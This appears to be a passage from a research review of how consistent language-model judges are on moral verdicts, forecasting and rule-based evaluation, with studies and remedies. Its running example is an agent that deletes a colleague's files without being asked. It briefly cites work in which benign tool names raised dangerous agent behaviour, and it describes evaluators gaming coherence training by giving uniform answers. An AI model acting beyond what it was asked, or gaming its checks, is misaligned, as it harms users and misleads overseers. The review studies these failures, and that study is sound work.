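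The 99-point figure is the largest among 135 combinations of model, scenario and level, so it doesn't measure the typical effect. It does show that for at least one model the wording almost completely determined the decision. The experiment doesn't identify which words were responsible, and the whole scenario changed at once, so a shift in tone or urgency could have mattered. A tester would have to isolate the feature and show that it has the same effect elsewhere before calling it a surface cue. The study cites earlier work of this kind, in which giving an agent's tools more harmless-sounding names made dangerous behaviour more likely.

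These models were also taking actions, not judging another agent's. An evaluator asked in a fresh conversation whether the agent should have stopped the leak might be more consistent than the agent was.

### Whether one judgment lies behind many answers

The most sceptical explanation is that the evaluator has no settled judgment and makes up each answer from the wording of the prompt. Contradictions alone can't establish this, because an evaluator can have a stable judgment and report it badly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this more directly by checking whether a single number for each case, inferred from some of a model's answers, could predict its other answers.

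They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 questions about each case. One asked for a probability, two asked for a rating or a range, and 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to accept a bet. For the decisions, the test assumes that

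log[P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β log[z / (1 − z)],

where z is the model's degree of belief about the case, from 0 to 1. α and β can differ between questions, but β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

For the most capable models, predictions for a held-back question ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve them. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

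An evaluator can pass this test and still contradict itself. Suppose a model assigns an event a 60% chance but rejects a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking at any probability above one third, so the answers conflict if the model's only goal is to maximize expected points. But if it reliably accepts such bets above 70% and rejects them below, both answers come from the same belief. Smolin and Wilder found that thresholds varied with the framing in the weaker models, while such effects were largely absent in the strongest. In the formula, a shifted threshold appears as a different α for that question, as would a habit of answering "no".

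The researchers also found that a model's belief can change while it is reasoning. They had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, and asked for a probability several times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case. Two conversations about the same case can therefore reach different judgments, which then guide the later answers in each. To find out whether this explains a moral contradiction, a tester could ask "Was it wrong?" and "Was it acceptable?" separately after the same reasoning, and compare how often the answers conflict with how often they conflict after different reasoning.

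None of the three fields concerns morality, but *Same Judgment, Different Yes* offers related evidence from moral stories. It tested eight models in six languages and measured how each model's verdicts in each language departed from the average verdict on each story. It then compared these patterns across the 48 combinations of model and language. When the models chose between lettered statements, the closest match for 39 of the combinations was the same model in another language, compared with about five expected by chance. A model that made up its verdicts from the wording would be unlikely to keep its own pattern of disagreement in Chinese, German and Japanese.

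The match was much weaker, at 15 of 48, when the models answered in free sentences. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* suggests this is because most scores from free sentences were at one end of the scale, which hides finer differences, but it does not establish the cause.

### Coherence without correctness

An evaluator can have a settled judgment, report it coherently and be badly wrong. The table applies the three checks to three imaginary evaluators.

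| Evaluator | Opposite wordings | Restatement | Worse harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.5 to every statement | Passes | Passes | Passes, because every pair ties |
| Sees nothing wrong with cruelty, and calls it acceptable | Passes | Passes | Passes, because more cruelty makes no difference |
| Reverses the correct judgment, giving 1 − s instead of s | Passes | Passes | Fails whenever one case is really worse |

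The reversed evaluator would rate kindness as wrong and torture as right, but its probabilities for "wrong" and "not wrong" would still add up to 1, and restating a case would not change its verdict. Only the worse-harm check can catch it, because only that check includes the moral claim that one act is worse than another. Whether it does depends on how the tester writes the rule. Libert and colleagues accept consistent movement in either direction as harm increases, because they chose which action to record for ease of detection and do not treat that action as right or wrong. A rule like that would pass the reversed evaluator if it were applied to severity ratings.

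Researchers who look for beliefs inside a model face a related problem. Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that many properties of sentences besides truth are coherent, and give "most Westerners believe this" as an example. Similarly, an evaluator could pass every negation check while reporting what its developer's policy forbids, or what the villain of a novel would condemn, so the check can't show whose standard the evaluator is applying.

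### Whether inconsistent forecasters are less accurate

Incoherence could still be a useful warning sign if incoherent evaluators tend to make more mistakes. Forecasting is a good way to test this because the outcomes eventually become known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* compared consistency violations with accuracy for models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, some tested both with and without written reasoning. It used 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 that a model wrote from news articles.

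The study measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores 0.04, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with more serious violations were less accurate. The first number in each cell is based on violations measured by the profit a trader could guarantee, and the second on violations measured by how unlikely they would be from random error alone.

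| Forecasting check | Closest moral check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | Opposite wordings | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
| Paraphrases | Restatement | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| An event and something it implies | Worse harm | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.30 |
| Conditional probability | None | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| All ten checks combined | None | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

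The conditional check uses the probabilities of one event, of a second event if the first happens, and of both happening. The first two multiplied should equal the third. Consistency on this check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. Consistency on the three checks closest to the moral ones predicted it only moderately on the website questions and hardly at all on the news questions, where more consistent answers to negated questions went with slightly worse accuracy.

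These correlations are imprecise because they compare only 14 forecasters on the website questions and 12 on the news questions. If the forecasters are treated as independent, a correlation of 0.60 among 14 is compatible with a true value from about 0.10 to 0.86, and −0.36 among 12 with one from about −0.77 to 0.27. The negative results for negation could easily be due to chance. The study also excluded forecasters that did worse than always answering 0.5, because including one could have inflated the correlation.

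Better models may be both more accurate and more consistent, without one causing the other. The researchers also correlated the same Brier scores with the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam, and got 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. On the website questions, the negation check was therefore only slightly more informative than an exam unrelated to forecasting. When the researchers adjusted one model's forecasts to make them more consistent, accuracy did not reliably improve.

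A correlation across forecasters between violations and error also doesn't tell a user which forecasts to distrust. A user would need to know whether a forecaster is more often wrong on the questions where it contradicts itself. That might be true even if forecasters with many violations were no worse overall.

The result only partly carries over to moral verdicts. No later event shows whether the deletion was wrong, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for a verdict on it. Bonagiri and colleagues measured the similarity of models' answers to paraphrased moral questions and concluded that accuracy and consistency are not directly related. *Consistency Checks* also cites Raj and colleagues, who found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that has learned a popular error will repeat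 it no matter how the question is phrased, and the same could happen with a popular moral prejudice.

Cases that people agree about, such as the 59 clear-cut stories in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, allow a partial test. Researchers could check whether evaluators that contradict themselves more on contested stories also make more mistakes on the clear-cut ones. If they do, that would support treating contradictions as a warning sign, though only for moral standards close to the ones people already share.

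### Whether incoherent answers rule out moral beliefs

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently incoherent system has no beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein attribute to Donald Davidson and David Lewis the view that a system must be coherent before we can attribute any belief to it. If someone says that the deletion was wrong, then that it wasn't, and sees no difficulty, it is unclear what it would mean to say that they believe either claim. Davidson required only that beliefs form a *largely* coherent system, so one contradiction would not be enough to show that a system has no beliefs.

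Several arguments about language models have this form. Libert and colleagues found that none of their nine models behaved coherently across all three scenarios, and suggest that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to agents built on language models. Their claim is about having a stable policy, not about belief, but the reasoning is similar. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses a broader argument by Stoljar and Zhang that language models would be rational if they could think, but that any inferences they made would be incorrect. They argue that the models' starting beliefs would be about patterns of words and would not support conclusions about the world.

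One objection is that people think and have beliefs even though they are incoherent. They treat forbidding and not allowing differently, and sometimes condemn a larger fraud less than a smaller one. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) gives the example of one treatment with a 10% death rate and another with a 90% survival rate. Most people prefer the second, although the death rates are the same, but we wouldn't conclude that these people have no beliefs about medicine.

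Dentella and colleagues add that responding to such wording may be useful, because a doctor might choose a hopeful description after considering what other treatments are available. This defence works when the choice of words conveys information, but it is much less convincing for a preference for the word "no" or for the second option in a list.

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that coherence comes in degrees, and that the more coherent a model's internal representation is, the more sense it makes to call it belief-like. Their three other requirements also come in degrees: the representation should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model writes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) examines whether language models represent the world internally and whether they have robust dispositions to act, and defends attributing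 beliefs to them against several sceptical objections.

People who think models may have such beliefs disagree about where to look for them. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs from a language model's behaviour alone, and preferred to examine its internal activity. Smolin and Wilder found that behaviour was enough to predict the answers of capable models in three fields. They appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. But a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that the hidden number is a belief.

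Looking inside the model doesn't avoid the problem of contradictions. A *probe* is a small separate program meant to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether the model treats a sentence as true. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that one probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences. The probe may have failed rather than the model. A yes-or-no question is also a way of measuring belief, and it can fail in the same way.

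Moral beliefs are harder to establish than factual ones because the accuracy requirement can only be tested on questions with settled answers. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude disputed claims such as "humans have free will" from tests of accuracy, and contested moral cases would have to be excluded too. A tester could keep only cases on which nearly everyone agrees, but anyone who thinks that moral claims are never true or false would reject even those. For that person, the evidence for a moral belief has to come from coherence, uniformity and use, so incoherence weakens the claim that a model has a moral belief more than it would weaken the same claim about a factual one.

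A different response is that the demand for coherence may not apply to language models. *Are language models rational?* (2024) considers the objection that it is unclear why a model should be logically coherent, and that the probabilities it gives to words are not degrees of belief. If the objection is right, contradictory answers would not make a model irrational. People who use the model as an evaluator would still have reason to demand coherence, because they act on its verdicts.

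Users may even have reason to demand more coherence from an evaluator than from a person. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) found that the moral judgments of Delphi, a question-answering model, depended on how questions were worded. The study quotes a critic named Jaques: "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." If a person judges two identical deletions differently, that is one mistake, but an evaluator may repeat it for every user who chooses the same wording.

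By contrast, in *Position*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six kinds of moral consistency and argue that a model can sometimes have good reason to depart from each. They would permit a departure only if recognisable moral or contextual reasons justify it and the model makes those reasons transparent. An evaluator could meet this condition when it treats two similar cases differently and explains why. But it is hard to see what reason could justify giving the same answer to two exactly opposite questions about one case.

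Smolin and Wilder's method could make the debate about moral belief more concrete. A tester could ask an evaluator for a verdict on the deletion and a severity rating, then ask whether to stop the agent, whether to report it and whether it owes the colleague an apology. The tester would hold back some of the answers and try to predict them from the rest. If one number per case predicted the held-back answers across hundreds of such cases, an occasional "no" to both "wrong" and "acceptable" would be weak evidence that the evaluator has no moral view. If even a few numbers per case could not predict them, it would be hard to say what the evaluator's moral view was.

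## Making an evaluator's verdicts agree

Users of an evaluator need one verdict on the deleted files, whether or not the evaluator has moral beliefs. If its answers conflict, users can combine them differently, ask a person to decide, or change the prompt, model or rules.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average over opposite wordings | How the tester combines the answers | The model and its judgment of the case |
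| Read the whole reply | How the tester records each answer | The model and its habits |
| Ask for both answers, or for reasoning first | The prompt, and through it the answers | The trained model |
| Train for coherence | The model | Whether its verdicts are right |
| Rewrite the rules | The standard the model applies | The model |
| Refer conflicting cases | Who decides | The evaluator |

### Averaging over opposite wordings

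In the earlier example where the colleague has a copy (p = 0.45 and r = 0.35), support for "wrong" is 0.45 under one wording and 0.65 under the other. Averaging them gives 0.55 and cancels the habit of answering "no", which lowered the first figure by 0.10 and raised the second by 0.10. A developer who asked only "Was it wrong?" would probably have got a "no", although the average slightly favours "wrong".

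The pull towards "no" cancels exactly only if it is equally strong under both wordings. If it were 0.10 on "wrong" and 0.20 on "acceptable", the two figures would be 0.45 and 0.75. Their average, 0.60, would be too high by 0.05, which is half the difference between the pulls.

A very strong habit also pulls the average of the two wordings towards 0.5, because probabilities can't go beyond 0 or 1. On the S-shaped curve that Huang fits, a model with a slight stance (θ = 0.1) and a transition width of 0.2 has a probability of 0.62 without any push from the wording. With a push of 0.8 in each direction, the two wordings give 0.99 and 0.03, which average 0.51. That is still on the right side of 0.5, but it would take several hundred answers to each wording to establish this.

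Opposite wordings also don't cancel a preference for an option's position. When the models in *Same Judgment, Different Yes* chose between two lettered statements, they favoured the one listed second by 0.05 on average, and the one that repeated the question's term by 0.08. Removing both preferences takes four prompts per case, one for each combination of wording and option order.

There is good evidence that averages of this kind measure something stable. In Huang's work, models' averaged yes-or-no answers had a typical correlation of 0.87 with the decisions in the same models' free-form responses.

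But a stable judgment can still be mistaken. Suppose the evaluator misreads the story and thinks the files belonged to the agent. It answers "yes, wrong" with probability 0.05 and "yes, acceptable" with probability 0.75, so support for "wrong" is 0.05 from the first answer and 0.25 from the second, with an average of 0.15. Averaging removes the same habit of 0.10 as before, but the resulting verdict is confident and still based on the misreading.

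### Reading the whole reply

A program that reads only the first word of a reply may record a false contradiction when the question is negative, such as "Wasn't it wrong?" Reading the whole sentence fixes this error without changing the model.

It does little about the preference for "no" on plain questions. The two readings in *Same Judgment, Different Yes* disagreed so rarely on those questions that switching from one to the other could change the average preference of −0.11 by only about 0.03. Most of the preference must therefore come from the sentences themselves.

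Free sentences also gave a definite verdict less often, 85% of the time compared with 99% for yes-or-no answers. Some of the other 15% may be sensible replies that a yes-or-no format would have suppressed, but a developer still has to decide how to handle them.

### Repairing one check at a time

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues reduced negation violations by having models answer each forecasting question together with its opposite. The table shows those results and the same prompt's effect on strong violations of two other checks. The conditional check tests whether P(A | B)P(B) equals P(B | A)P(A) for two events, A and B.

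| Model | Check | Original prompt | Question and negation together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Negation (175 pairs) | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4 | Paraphrase (104 questions) | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4 | Conditional (51 sets) | 58.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Negation | 52.6% | 37.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Paraphrase | 30.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Conditional | 68.6% | 51.0% |

Paraphrase violations rose in both models. GPT-4's increase was five questions out of 104, which could be chance, and Fluri and colleagues call the result only "a small bit of evidence" that consistency on one check does not necessarily extend to others. They also told the model to rewrite each question in a standard form before answering, to reduce paraphrase violations, but GPT-4's rate rose from 12.5% to 14.4%.

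They cared whether repairing an evaluator's failures on one check would improve its results on others, because developers can train and test on only a limited number of checks. If it reliably did, a good score on a few checks would be some evidence of consistency in general.

Later work supports the weaker half of their result, that fixing one kind of inconsistency may not fix others. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions, then adjusts the answers to remove the profit a trader could make from their inconsistency. This made the forecasts more consistent on the check used for the adjustment, and repeating the procedure increased the gain, but results on other checks did not reliably improve. This doesn't show that repairs do harm, so the evidence for a rise in paraphrase violations still comes from two old models.

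Enforcing a relation can improve results when a question has a definite answer. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) asks a model whether a statement follows from a set of premises, asks the same about the statement's negation, and makes the two labels consistent. This improved results for both models tested, and they answered "unknown" less often when the premises determined the answer. The paper warns that a system can satisfy the relation and still be wrong. In the case of the deleted files, no premises determine which of two conflicting verdicts should change.

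### A list of rules and each rule alone

Evaluators often apply a long written policy, and their verdict can depend on whether they see all of it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks a chatbot whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot suggests a dose and says it would probably try the drug for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was shown only a rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it was shown the whole list of rules, including that one.

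They tested six judge models on 500 conversations with 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Each verdict counts as 1 for "yes, violated", ½ for "unsure" and 0 for "no". If Y₁ to Yₖ are the verdicts on the k rules in separate calls, and Y is the verdict on the whole list, the judge is inconsistent when

Y ≠ max(Y₁, ..., Yₖ).

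So a response that breaks one rule should also count as breaking the list. The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and on 40% to 80% with all 57.

Part of that growth would occur even without any effect of context. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of single-rule calls, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is 2% with two rules and 44% with 57. But random errors alone can't explain the direction of the differences. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate inside the list, almost always a lower one. All six judges were more lenient there on a rule against pursuing objectives other than the assigned ones, which matters when judging an agent that deletes files without being asked.

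Greater leniency isn't always a mistake. The list includes both "Be thorough but efficient" and "Be concise and conversational", and a reply that fails one rule in isolation may be a fair compromise between the two. The formula is therefore a strict coherence requirement only if every rule is absolute or the judge sees any exceptions each time. Liao and colleagues did include explicitly referenced rules in the single-rule calls, but the original list contains few priorities. They object that the judge sets priorities the rule-writers never chose.

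They tried three kinds of remedy:

- **Prompting.** Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict reduced inconsistency for Olmo 3, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for Muse Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5. The overall verdict nearly always matched the verdicts in the same reply. The conflict was with the separate calls, so the judges could add up their findings but reached different findings when they saw the whole list.
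- **Training.** Rewarding Gemma 4 31B when its overall verdict matched what its original single-rule verdicts implied cut inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5% on new conversations. It changed 36.4% of the overall verdicts and only 3.7% of the verdicts on individual rules.
- **Amending the rules.** The researchers had Gemma 4 31B rewrite the list to make it less ambiguous, and had the same model search for cases that remained unclear. The two best rewrites made 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations consistent, and made about 4% inconsistent.

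Training made the overall verdicts stricter because the researchers chose the single-rule verdicts as the target. They say training in the other direction would be equally valid. The fall to 37.5% therefore shows that training can produce agreement, but not that the new verdicts are better.

The rewritten lists added exemptions and stated which rules take priority. These additions make the judge's hidden choices visible, but they also change the policy, so a person has to check that the new version still forbids what it should. Stating priorities doesn't reliably reduce inconsistency. When the researchers restored the Model Spec's own ranking of rules, inconsistency fell for three judges, rose for two and did not change significantly for the sixth.

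### Reasoning before the verdict

Having an evaluator explain a case before judging it usually improves consistency. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had thirteen models compare six replies to each of 650 questions. The models judged every pair of replies in both orders, and a pair counted as inconsistent if the verdict depended on the order. The replies in the easy set came from models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all came from one model.

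The judges normally explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. When the researchers asked for the verdict alone, most models became less consistent on both sets. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B's inconsistency rose by 52%, but a few strong models, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed about as consistent or improved. Explaining first therefore seems to matter less for some strong judges, at least when the replies are close in quality.

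It also helped to have the judge first write one set of criteria for each question and then use it for every pair, which reduced inconsistent pairs by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the judges had been shifting their standards from pair to pair. A moral evaluator could similarly state when deleting someone else's files is permissible before it reads the different versions of the story, although it would apply a bad standard just as consistently as a good one.

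Results on logic questions are similarly mixed. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but answered all reformulations of a question consistently only 60.3% of the time. Reasoning raised its consistency to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 was consistent 86.6% of the time with or without reasoning.

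On moral questions in Huang's experiment, reasoning greatly reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for "no" but introduced one in GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini's deviation from a coherent total was +0.01 without reasoning, +0.19 with some reasoning and +0.11 with more. Developers should measure the effect of reasoning on each evaluator rather than assume that more is better.

### How training for coherence can go wrong

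Suppose a developer trains an evaluator on pairs of opposite questions and penalises the absolute deviation |p + r − 1|. An evaluator that gives 0.5 to every question incurs zero penalty. So does one that always answers "yes" to "Was it wrong?" and "no" to "Was it acceptable?". Neither has to read the case, so training may produce evaluators like these more easily than one that judges carefully.

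Adding the other checks doesn't remove the problem, because an evaluator that always gives the same verdict will also give it when a question is restated, and will rate every pair of harms equally. The measures that Feng and colleagues use have the same gap, since a judge that called every pair of replies equal would be perfectly consistent in both orders. Across their thirteen judges, inconsistency had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the error rate on questions with known answers, but this correlation may not hold once developers train judges to score well on consistency.

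Liao and colleagues' training carries the same risk. With 57 rules, separate calls will often find at least one violation, so a judge could earn a fairly good score by answering "yes, violated" about every conversation. They checked for this by counting the answers, and Gemma 4 31B still gave all three answers after training.

A developer can detect most of these failures by withholding some tests from training.

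| What the evaluator may have learned | Held-out check that would detect it |
|---|---|
| To answer "unsure", or 0.5, every time | Count undecided answers before and after training, and test cases with an agreed verdict |
| To condemn or excuse everything | Include both clear violations and clearly acceptable acts |
| To match the two trained phrases | Use a new pair, such as "permissible" and "impermissible" |
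| To ignore how bad the harm was | Ask how much damage each deletion did, where a tie is hard to defend |
| To replace a good verdict with a bad one that fits | Have people review a sample of the verdicts that training changed |

The clear cases also need to be new, because an evaluator could memorise a fixed set. Using them means relying on an answer key again, although only for cases on which people already agree.

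### Sending disagreements to a person

A developer can treat a conflict between two verdicts as a reason to refer the case to a person, instead of forcing the verdicts to agree. The number of cases referred depends heavily on how the developer detects a conflict. Suppose the evaluator gives one sampled answer to each question, and the developer refers the case if both are "yes" or both are "no". With p = 0.45 and r = 0.35, the developer refers the case 51.5% of the time (0.45 × 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.65). For the much clearer case where a year's work is gone, with p = 0.70 and r = 0.10, this still happens 34% of the time.

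Removing the habit would hardly help, because with p = 0.80 and r = 0.20 the answers would still conflict in 32% of runs, purely by chance. Repeating each question and referring only the cases where the averaged support is close to 0.5 would avoid most of these referrals, but would require more calls to the model.

Huang suggests a narrower rule of referring only the 1% to 2% of free-text replies that make no clear commitment. That would add little work, but the rate comes from prompts with an instruction to state a decision. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, which used a looser instruction to answer in one sentence, about 15% of replies took no side, so the same rule would refer far more cases.

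The figures from Feng and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how long people would need to review inconsistent judgments, though only for comparisons of replies, not for moral verdicts. Their most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was inconsistent on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones. Graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes on an easy pair and 10.4 minutes on a hard one. Referring every inconsistent pair to such researchers would therefore take about 9 hours per thousand easy pairs judged and 43 hours per thousand hard ones.

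Human reviewers may not resolve the conflict. When different people judged the two orders of the same hard pair, their verdicts conflicted 33% of the time, more often than Gemini's did. Referring a contested deletion to a person makes that person responsible for the decision, but a second person might have decided differently.

Referral also misses every mistake the evaluator makes consistently. If the evaluator misreads whose files they were, it will excuse the agent in both answers and nobody will review the case. Training for coherence can make this worse, because it may remove the conflict that would have prompted a review without correcting the mistake. A developer who wants both remedies could train on one set of wordings and use another to detect cases to refer. To find out what referral misses, people would also have to review a random sample of the cases where the answers agreed.
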